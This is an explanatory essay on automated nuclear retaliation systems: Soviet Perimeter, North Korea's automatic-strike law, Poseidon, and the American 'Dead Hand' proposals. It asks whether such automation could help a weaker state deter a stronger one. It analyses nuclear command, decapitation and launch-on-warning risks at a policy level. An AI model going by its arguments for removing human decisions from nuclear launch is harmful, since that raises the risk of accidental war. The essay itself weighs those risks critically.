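# Automated nuclear retaliation as a deterrent: could AI help a weaker state deter a stronger one?

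## How the threat of retaliation protects a weaker state

An automated nuclear retaliation system, once people have switched it on, can launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions without any further human decision. The idea dates from the Cold War, when planners feared that a surprise attack might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. Progress in artificial intelligence has revived discussion of it, particularly for states that face a much stronger nuclear rival. Whether it could help such a state depends on how the threat of retaliation protects a state from attack.

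Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or do it more harm than good. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers research organisation, that nuclear deterrence depends above all on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating nuclear strike. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that contests between nuclear states depend less on which state is stronger than on which will accept more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war.

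A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear exchange. If the attacker aims it at the enemy's nuclear weapons, to prevent or reduce retaliation, strategists call it a counterforce strike. A decapitation strike kills the leaders, or cuts the communications, needed to order retaliation. A state's nuclear command and control consists of the leaders, communications, sensors and procedures it uses to decide on and order nuclear use. Military writers often call this NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications.

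A situation has strategic stability when no side has an incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Stability removes the pressure to shoot first out of fear, but war remains possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) points out that a state may still choose war deliberately if it sees its core interests at stake. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, uses a wider definition, which also requires that no side has an incentive to race for more weapons. She starts from the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who expected nuclear weapons to make leaders cautious because they allow "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". A weak state can benefit from that calculation as much as a strong one, provided that its few weapons would reach their targets.

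### Assured retaliation and mutually assured destruction

Mutually assured destruction (MAD), which people often equate with deterrence, is a demanding standard because each side must be able to destroy the other even after being struck first. To meet it, the staff of Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted the bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. Even this required a smaller arsenal than the earlier plan to hit Soviet forces and spare cities, since cities and car factories are much easier to destroy than hardened silos or mobile weapons. The figure was also partly a budget device. William Kaufmann, who had worked on it, said in 1996 that its main purpose was to fend off the Air Force. It is therefore a poor guide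 to the minimum needed to deter an attack.

Assured retaliation is a more modest posture that deters by making a damaging second strike nearly certain. It does not require equal arsenals or the ability to destroy the attacker. The weaker state has to threaten enough damage that the attacker expects to lose more than it would gain by winning, even after allowing for the chance that retaliation never comes. A stronger state that could annihilate the weaker one may still hold back if retaliation could ruin a few of its cities, because nothing it could take is worth those cities.

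### The French doctrine of the weak deterring the strong

French officers developed this reasoning furthest. By the late 1950s Soviet missiles threatened American cities, and President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would accept its own destruction to save France. He argued for an independent nuclear force in a speech at the École Militaire in November 1959, before France had tested a bomb. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* credits the theory to General Pierre Gallois, who called it *dissuasion du faible au fort*, deterrence of the strong by the weak. According to Theatrum Belli's *29 juin 1911 naissance du général Pierre Marie Gallois*, Gallois himself credited Admiral Castex, who had published an article on the idea in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima.

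De Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake". Peet (1964), in *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion*, explained this to American readers with an example. The Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, but it would hardly accept the same losses to annihilate France. It follows that the less an attacker stands to gain from destroying a country, the smaller the force needed to deter it, so a middling country can manage with a middling arsenal. France's first bombs had a yield of about sixty kilotons. By yield alone, it would have taken more than 6,000 of them to reach the 400 megatons that McNamara's staff wanted from each part of the American force. France openly aimed its bombs at Moscow, Leningrad and other cities, because a small force would achieve nothing against missile silos.

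Peet also expressed the doctrine as a formula, in which the deterrent effect is the value of the military means multiplied by the threatened state's will to resist. If either is zero, so is the effect. Peet called the product "credibility", but strategists now mostly use that word more narrowly, to mean how strongly the target of a threat believes that the other side would carry it out.

In his boldest example, Gallois wrote that if the Hungarian government had been able to inflict "three Hiroshimas" on the Soviet Union in November 1956, Moscow would probably have negotiated instead of crushing the uprising. Peet found this reasonable, given how strongly Washington reacted to a small Soviet missile force in Cuba. But Soviet troops were already stationed in Hungary, and they might have seized three bombs kept in known places before anyone could load them on an aircraft.

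The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter criticized the same weakness in general terms. In the essay excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he named Gallois among the many eminent people who thought that a stalemate follows almost automatically once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter thought the requirements for such a stalemate were stringent. There were also doubts in France. When the lower house of parliament, the Assemblée nationale, debated the law to fund the French force, one opponent called the force minor and asked whether it would be effective or justified. These objections don't refute the idea that a weaker state needs to inflict only limited damage, but they cast doubt on whether a small force could do even that after being attacked.

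China and the United States are the most important unequal pair today. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, updated for 2026), by the same analysts, puts the American military stockpile at about 3,700, six times as many, excluding about 1,300 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but 1,000 would still be only about a quarter of the American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

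China's leaders accepted a far wider gap for decades. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) quotes Mao telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy a country like West Germany. In the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, Beijing judged its force sufficient and stopped building. As late as 2019 it had roughly 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that could not reach the American mainland. Zhang attributes the growth since then to a change of main adversary, arguing that the old force could no longer reliably retaliate in the face of American counterforce weapons and missile defences.

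Tong Zhao, whose review essay Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises, disagrees with that account. He thinks Beijing expanded its arsenal largely because it believed that apparent weakness invites American assertiveness, with the wider aim of shaking US confidence in its dominance. The two accounts differ about what Beijing wants from its weapons, but on both, how many are enough changes over time and depends partly on the opponent's forces. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France, too, would add warheads, its first increase since 1992. Fried treats this as a possible erosion of the old rule of strict sufficiency.

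### What retaliation requires

To retaliate after an attack, a state needs enough of its weapons to survive, an order to launch to reach them, and enough of them to get through the enemy's defences. The number of warheads it had before the war is therefore not enough to predict how many would reach their targets. Lalwani described how an attacker could prevent retaliation at each of these steps. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the command network, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival still fires.

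To help their nuclear weapons survive a first strike, states harden silos or hide and move the weapons. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. One submarine may hold as many as 200 warheads, so if a single submarine survives, the attack has probably failed. The retaliating missiles must also get past the attacker's defences, which are a growing worry for states with small arsenals. According to SIPRI, the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion.

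Once a state's weapons have survived an attack, someone with authority must be alive to order retaliation, decide to do so, and get a message to the crews before the weapons can be launched and penetrate the attacker's defenses. In France, only the president can order nuclear use, which keeps control tight but also gives an attacker one very valuable target.

Some invented figures show how the requirements combine. Suppose that a tenth of a 620-warhead force survives an attack, that the order reaches half of the survivors, and that a third of the warheads launched fall to defences:

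620 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 21

The prospect of twenty-one warheads hitting its cities would appall any attacker. But if command fails completely, no warheads arrive, even if hundreds of weapons survive the first strike. Decapitation is tempting because command can fail all at once, while survival and penetration usually fail by degrees.

Automated launch helps a state give the order to retaliate. It replaces a leader who may be dead or may hesitate, and it shortens the chain of messages, although the system still needs a working link to the launchers. It does not help submarines stay hidden or warheads get past interceptors, and it cannot fire a warhead that is not on its missile. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China has deployed at most about 34 warheads and stores the vast majority apart from their launchers. With warheads stored this way, an automatic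 launch signal would mostly reach missiles without warheads, so China would first have to change how it keeps its weapons in peacetime.

The one partial exception is a system that launches before the enemy's missiles land, which also keeps the weapons from being destroyed. Such a system carries a much greater risk of launching by mistake.

### The degrees of automation

"AI in nuclear command" can mean anything from software that better filters radar data to a machine that launches weapons. Most of the details are secret, but Kristensen and Korda report that analysts assume AI is now used mainly for support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. The discussion below goes from the least automation of the launch decision to the most.

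In machine-assisted warning, software sorts the data from satellites and radars and flags whatever looks like a missile launch. Officers then judge whether the warning is real. Faster detection could give leaders more time to think. But as Horowitz notes, there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones, and nobody can be sure how well it would detect a real attack.

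With decision advice, a program also recommends a response, but a person still chooses. The danger is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output and no longer checking it for errors. A short deadline makes hasty judgement more likely.

Semi-automatic retaliation passes launch authority to surviving officers, for instance when sensors detect a nuclear attack and the high command does not answer. Most accounts describe the Soviet system Perimeter this way. It resembles pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. In both cases a person still decides whether to fire, but in a semi-automatic system a machine, rather than the officers, determines whether the conditions have been met.

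Automatic launch after detonations removes that person from the decision. The system fires once its sensors register nuclear explosions on home territory. In a cautious design, it must also have lost contact with the leadership. Automatic launch on warning goes further, because the system fires when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any has landed. Launch on warning need not be automatic, since a state can build the sensors and alert forces for it and leave the choice to its leaders. The Pentagon says China is building a launch-on-warning capability, but that does not by itself imply that a machine would make the decision.

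Neither automatic system leaves a human decision between the signal and the launch, but one that launches on a missile warning is more likely to start a war by mistake than one that waits for nuclear detonations. A nuclear explosion produces a flash, a blast wave, a ground tremor and radiation, which separate instruments can detect and check against each other. A missile warning is an inference about an explosion that has not happened yet. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American attack that did not exist, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction. A machine wired to launch on that warning could have started a nuclear war, while one that waited for detonations would not have launched.

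A system built to launch on warning also leaves only minutes for anyone to correct it, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. If the weapons are safe from attack, the designers can instead make the system wait for hours after detonations in case a surviving leader makes contact.

Automatic launch after detonations is still dangerous. It could mistake an accident or a single limited strike for an all-out attack, or fire at the wrong country, even if surviving leaders would have preferred to stop. But it is mostly at risk of these errors only after a nuclear weapon has gone off, while automatic launch on warning can fire by mistake even in peacetime. Such a mistake is an example of what Zatsepina calls accidental escalation, in which a malfunction produces an outcome that nobody planned.

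A state can wait for detonations before retaliating only if its weapons can survive the attack. A state whose missiles sit in a few known places gains little from a system that reacts after they are destroyed, so it would need one that fires on warning. More generally, Horowitz expects that the less confidence a state has in its second strike, the more likely it is to accept dangerous uses of AI in its nuclear forces.

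## What states have built and written into law

As far as outsiders know, no state has ever given a machine-learning system the power to launch nuclear weapons. The systems states have built are older and simpler. In the 1980s the Soviet Union completed Perimeter, a network of sensors, bunkers and radio-carrying rockets meant to send a launch order even after an attack had killed the leadership. Russia still operates it. North Korea has promised by law to launch an automatic nuclear strike if its command comes under attack. Russia has also tested Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that writers often mention alongside Perimeter and the North Korean law, though it does a different job.

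### How Perimeter works

The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* is a history of the late Cold War, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials deliberately leaked that part. NATO was also preparing to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

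Perimeter does nothing until the leadership switches it on. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, calls this step the preliminary command. It allows the command posts to transmit a launch order later, but does not itself order a launch. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993), who interviewed Russians who had designed and run the system, describes what seems to be the same step. The General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and the station can then act on its own.

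Accounts differ on when leaders would switch Perimeter on. Hoffman and Podvig say it would be after a warning of incoming missiles, so the system might be on for only minutes. Others say it would be during a crisis, which could last for weeks. Waiting longer leaves less time for an accident to set the system off, but an attack without warning could kill the leaders before they switch it on.

Once on, the system monitors home territory for nuclear explosions. Two Soviet veterans each described a combination of sensors to John Hines, who was interviewing former officials under a Pentagon contract. His notes appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he and his staff had designed the trigger, listed seismic, light and radiation sensors. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic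 Rocket Forces, listed sensors for light, radioactivity and overpressure, the jump in air pressure from a blast.

The system also checks whether the high command still responds. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for Wired, described the sequence in an NPR interview carried by KPBS (2009). He said the system first looks for evidence of a nuclear hit, then tries to reach the defence ministry, and shuts itself off if somebody there responds. Hoffman instead describes a checklist of three conditions: the switch is on, the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are dead, and there is evidence of nuclear strikes. In both accounts, silence from the high command is not enough on its own. This is sensible because people inside a bunker could not tell whether the leadership was dead or a cable had been cut.

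If all the conditions hold, authority passes to people who would normally never have it. Hoffman says three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. Thompson refers to "some junior official in a bunker".

Their order then has to cross a country whose cables and radio stations the attack has probably wrecked, so Perimeter broadcasts it from rockets in flight. In Blair's account, the Moscow station sends the launch order and unlock codes through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Command rockets at those sites record the order, launch themselves and transmit it to the missile fields below during a flight of about 30 minutes. Surviving missiles in silos then fire without any action by their crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Podvig. The system therefore still needs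 a few officers to give the order, but it bypasses the local launch crews, any of whom might have refused to fire.

The Soviet military rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in the test. Blair later learned that the General Staff had activated the radio station from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the chain of transmission worked, but much weaker evidence about the sensors, since there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

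The United States faced the same problem and relied more on people. Thompson notes that it kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock and told Moscow about it. Blair adds that American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. These conditions were nearly the same as Perimeter's, but American officers judged whether they had been met. Blair dates this pre-delegation from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that it was still in force.

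### Whether a fully automatic version existed

Soviet planners also considered a version with no officers in the bunker. Hoffman uses the name "Dead Hand" only for this version, and says the planners drew up plans but did not go ahead because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. Many other writers use the name for all of Perimeter, which has caused much confusion.

Surikov's testimony supports Hoffman. Surikov told Hines in September 1993 that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry had both approved his automatic trigger. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, and the trigger "was never realized".

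The trusted general was Korobushin, who had told Hines the opposite nine months earlier. Hines and colleagues record him saying that a system was in place that would automatically launch every remaining missile, without anyone pushing a button, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin replied that the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis.

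Both records are summaries from notes, and both men were recalling secret work from years before. Surikov was describing the failure of his own project, which people seldom invent. Korobushin was explaining to an American why targeting the Soviet leadership would have been futile, so he had a reason to make the system sound as certain as possible. There is also a document from the time, a 1985 internal paper in which Oleg Belyakov, who ran the military industry department of the party's Central Committee, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website, reproduces the passage. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained about neglect of a system that the military already had, although the proposal could have been taken up later.

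Blair's account falls in between. He wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automated. This team may well be Hoffman's duty officers, described as machine operators and not as decision makers. None of these accounts settles whether their orders left them free to refuse, which is probably the most important unknown about Perimeter. In 1993 some American intelligence analysts called the system's existence unlikely but possible, according to a New York Times report that the Roanoke Times (1993) reprinted.

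In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". He now writes that the system was already capable of automatic operation in the 1980s, but that the Soviet military did not operate it that way. This account also best fits the rest of the evidence. The equipment could probably have run without people, but officers were normally in the bunker, and there is no good evidence that anyone ever took them out. In the terms used earlier, Perimeter was a semi-automatic system that its operators could perhaps have made automatic.

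### Secrecy, and what Russians have said since

A deterrent works only if the adversary knows about it, and Perimeter stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it went into service, never heard of it at the time. We therefore can't judge from Perimeter's Cold War record whether such a system deters. Belyakov had seen that a deterrent must be known to the adversary, and his proposal included notifying them. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications expert who worked on Perimeter, also came to think that Moscow should have made it public, Hoffman says.

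Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to habit, since Soviet officials hid things even from their own arms negotiators, and partly to the risk that the Americans would try to trick or destroy a system they knew about. He also thinks the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders more than American ones. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow in any case can wait to find out whether the radar has picked up missiles or a flock of geese.

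Korobushin's testimony does not fit that last explanation well. He had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, and he said their main objective was to launch before the enemy's warheads landed. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites. Surikov went further and said the basic posture was to strike first, because well-informed officials doubted that Soviet forces could absorb an attack and still respond. Podvig disagrees with both and says the posture of retaliating after an attack dates from the early 1970s. If either veteran is right, Perimeter was a backup to a plan for firing early, and having it did not persuade the military to wait.

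Russian officials have since spoken more openly about Perimeter. In the early 2010s General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, confirmed that it existed and was on alert. According to an English version of his remarks in Nosovsky (2017), published on the website Pravda.Ru, he added that an order to attack "may come from the system, not people". The system can be on alert without being switched on, since crews can stand by for years without receiving a preliminary command. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev taunted President Trump with the system on Telegram, reminding him how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

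The newest information concerns Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), an investigation with The Sunday Times and the Russian outlet Dossier Center, drew on more than two million procurement documents. It found that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel towers. Yesina's *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026), published in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, repeated the findings and quoted a Norwegian military lecturer who linked the work to America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

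Podvig accepts that the upgrade was large but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never deactivated the system. He also doesn't see the work as a sign of paranoia, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. A poster that Dossier Center found, with a history of the unit that runs the bunker, dates the project's first proposals to the late 1970s and the start of construction to 1982.

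Viktor Khalin, a retired general who took part in upgrading the bunker after 2005, has written that it can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. In automated mode, an operator sees that the conditions are met and turns the key, while in automatic mode the signal does this without the operator. Podvig doubts that the difference matters much when the operator is deep inside a mountain with little information beyond a red light. His doubt is reasonable, but an operator can still delay, try another phone line or decide that something is wrong.

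### North Korea's law

North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. If "the command and control system over the state nuclear forces" comes into danger "owing to an attack by hostile forces", the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". These quotations come from the English text by the state news agency KCNA, reproduced in Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. South Korea and the United States have simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as a warning to them that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent a nuclear strike.

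As written, the North Korean clause sets a much lower threshold than Perimeter did. The Soviet system required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, while the clause requires only danger to the command system. On a literal reading, a conventional missile aimed at a command bunker could be enough, even if the missile missed and Kim could still give orders. The clause also does not specify who decides whether the danger is real. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, which compares the text with the country's 2013 law, concludes that such clauses greatly increase the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

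North Korea has since revised its constitution. South Korea's unification ministry reported in May 2026 that Article 89 now explicitly gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, who "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear command, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The Institute suggests that North Korea did so because South Korea plans to strike its leaders and launchers in a war, and because it is spreading its weapons over more mobile launchers, which could lose contact with the centre.

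Article 89 does not repeal the automatic clause, but it makes it more plausible that people rather than a machine would carry it out. "Automatically" may mean that designated officers hold sealed orders to fire if an attack cuts them off, which would be pre-delegation. It is unclear whether Kim has delegated any launch authority. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes why the choice is difficult for him. He wants as much deterrence as possible from his weapons, but he governs through a highly personal system and might not want officers to have the power to launch without him.

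Little is known about any equipment behind North Korea's law. Since 2023 North Korean state media have reported on a computerised command network called the "nuclear trigger", including drills in which rocket units practised a nuclear counterattack. The reports describe commanders passing orders to units, but they do not establish that North Korea has sensors to confirm an attack, or anything that would launch without a human order. North Korea may have valued the word "automatic" in the law mainly for its effect on readers in Seoul and Washington.

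### Poseidon

President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon in March 2018 as a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A submarine carries it to sea, and a small reactor powers it, which would give it enough range to cross an ocean. In October 2025 Putin announced that, in a test, a submarine had launched one and the drone had run on its reactor for a time. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry Poseidon. Putin did not announce that the drone had entered service, so on this evidence it is still under development, with at least some working hardware.

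Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo is only partly relevant here, because it helps a warhead avoid the enemy's missile defenses by traveling underwater but does not help transmit the launch order. Nothing Russia has published suggests that the torpedo could start a war without a human decision, and a crew would have to release it.

After release, though, it would have to travel for many hours or even days with little human supervision, because ordinary radio barely penetrates seawater. It would need to steer, avoid obstacles and perhaps evade pursuers on its own. Russia has not said whether anyone could call it back if the war ended before it arrived. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but its flight is far shorter.

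### Fixed rules and learned systems

Perimeter runs on fixed rules, according to its designers and people who have studied it. Engineers chose the conditions in advance, and the equipment checks the sensor readings and the state of the communication lines against them. Someone with the plans could in principle list every combination of inputs that would produce a launch order. Such a system can still go wrong if a sensor fails or if the designers overlooked a case, such as a nuclear accident at a base during a crisis while the phone lines are down, though someone studying the plans could have found that case beforehand.

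A machine-learning system learns its rule from examples. It could use evidence too messy for a checklist, such as garbled radio traffic or a partial satellite picture, but nobody could list everything that would trigger it, and its only examples of attacks would be simulated.

There is no public evidence of machine learning in the launch chain of any of these systems, but for most of them too little is known to rule it out. Nobody outside Russia knows what software went into Object 1335 during the recent upgrade. Khalin's "automatic mode" does not imply machine learning, since a relay can also act automatically. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim told his party's congress in 2026 to develop AI for national defence, but no known evidence connects that instruction with nuclear command. Poseidon is the most likely of the three to use learned software, for navigation, but Russia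 has not disclosed whether it does.

If a weaker state wanted its own Perimeter, the decision rule would be the cheapest part, since it has only three conditions. The Soviet Union spent its money on hardened bunkers, buried antennas and command rockets, and better software replaces none of these. Machine learning would be more useful earlier in the process, in judging whether a warning is real, and Podvig thinks this is the automation to worry about. In Russia it affects the assessment of early-warning data and the decision to send the preliminary command, and in the United States it affects the assessment of the warning. Both countries have already automated much of this work. People at this stage have sometimes caught errors. Yarynich described how the command centre of the Soviet rocket forces once sent out a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and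 raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error and did nothing.

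## The case for automating retaliation

Podvig worries about machines that judge whether an attack is under way. A few writers would go further and let a machine order the response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, find very few scholars who advocate this, and even fairly optimistic writers on military AI want a person to make the decision. The argument is still a serious one. In its strongest form it has four premises:

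1. An attacker holds back if it expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from the attack.
2. An attacker can prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders or cutting their communications, even if some of the weapons survive.
3. A machine that people have switched on beforehand can still give the order, whatever has happened to the leaders.
4. The attacker knows about the machine and believes that it would work.

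If all four are true, a rational attacker stays at home and the machine never fires.

An automated system would also remove the doubt about whether a leader would choose to retaliate. Once a country lies in ruins, retaliation can no longer save it, and a surviving leader might see no point in killing millions of foreigners. An attacker could gamble on that restraint. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that a computer would not hold back unless its programmers had designed it to.

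Supporters can also argue that leaders who trust an automated system to retaliate don't need to fire on an ambiguous warning. Thompson thought this was Perimeter's main purpose. The benefit depends on the system launching only after detecting nuclear explosions.

Recent events have made the fear of decapitation more concrete. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first hour, a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026) groups his death with the American capture of Venezuela's president and calls the pattern a new paradigm in international relations. The leader of a small state at odds with Washington could reasonably expect to be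 among the first targets.

The same war also casts doubt on how much decapitation achieves. Iran quickly replaced its dead leaders and kept fighting until a deal in June. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, with unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were, and the government still held together. He thinks intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be that good. But Iran was fighting with conventional weapons, which many commanders can order into action, whereas a nuclear order often has to come from one person. By the time a successor takes over some days later, the attacker may have hunted down the launchers.

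### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

The best-known proposal is a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two Americans who have taught nuclear strategy to Air Force officers. Their main concern was how little time the United States would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, while a missile from a submarine takes about 15 minutes. Lowther and McGiffin quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile travelling at about five times the speed of sound might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles might give no warning at all, because they fly low on winding routes and radar may never detect them.

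Within that time the command system has to detect the attack, the president has to decide on a response, and the system has to direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin call the problem "attack-time compression". They also feared that an enemy would open with cruise missiles to destroy the links that carry the order. American planners distinguish a "thick line" of peacetime communications from a "thin line" meant to survive an attack. Lowther and McGiffin worried that both lines would fail before a president had decided.

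Their remedy was for the president to approve a set of responses before any attack. If an attack came, AI would detect it, pick the approved response that fitted best and direct the forces. They stressed that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Their proposal amounted to automatic launch on warning, the kind of automation most likely to start a war by mistake.

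AI was one of four options in the article. The United States could instead build a force able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles out of silos and onto roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to attack. Or it could place its own missiles so close to its rivals that they had equally little warning, in the hope of pushing them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three alternatives, and wrote that which path America took was not their primary concern. They thought a narrow AI system with limited tasks was more feasible than a general one that learned for itself, because a program can't practise nuclear war over and over as it can the board game Go.

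They wrote that the United States, once it knew about Perimeter, signalled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If true, this would be the best available evidence that such a system deters. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the secrecy around Perimeter, which lasted until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The article drew mostly critical replies, which Lowther (2019) answered that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He said the title was meant to provoke, and that critics had turned the argument into a straw man. He expected time pressure to change the order of events from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct", whether or not Americans liked it. To the objection that AI makes mistakes, he replied that people do too, especially under stress and in groups. He thought layers of safeguards, rather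 than perfect individuals, had prevented nuclear accidents, and that any AI would need the same layers. He expected the choice between AI and other remedies to take about a decade, and to wait until several technologies had matured.

In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) gave the fullest account of what they would automate. In peacetime, a newly elected president would review with advisers the ways an enemy might strike first and choose a response to each. Engineers would then enter these choices into a system with two modes. In manual mode, the software would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president which choice best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would select the matching response and authorise it itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so.

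Much of this would be useful even without the automatic mode, because thinking through the options in advance would help any leader. In a real attack a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, and according to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the exercises that rehearse that decision.

Lowther and McGiffin would use algorithms for narrow tasks, such as judging whether a heat signature seen from space is a missile launch, rather than give the job to a general AI. Several algorithms of different design would do each task, and the result would go forward only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would step in. Lowther and McGiffin would also keep the American practice of confirming a launch in two independent ways, first with infrared satellites and then with radar.

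This design gives AI some decision-making authority, although its proponents say it avoids doing so because the president has already decided. In automatic mode, the system still determines whether an attack is happening and which scenario it most resembles, and a real attack may not closely resemble any of the scenarios. The human safeguard is also weakest when the state most needs it, because the person who should settle a disagreement between the algorithms may be dead after a decapitation strike. The designers would have to decide whether the system then does nothing, which weakens the deterrent, or launches anyway, which abandons the safeguard.

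### Why the argument is stronger for a weaker state

The United States is a poor candidate for a dead hand because it has thousands of warheads, many on submarines that are hard to find, and could lose its president and most of its bases and still retaliate later. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect states in that position to keep their existing systems, because faster reactions aren't worth the added risk of an accident. Horowitz says North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to automate retaliation.

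North Korea has between 60 and 100 nuclear weapons, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026). An enemy might hope to destroy nearly all of them in one attack, but could hardly hope to do the same to the American arsenal. Command is also concentrated in Kim Jong Un, and the revised constitution strengthens his authority over the nuclear forces, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). If he has not delegated any of that authority, killing him with a single bomb could prevent the surviving weapons from being launched.

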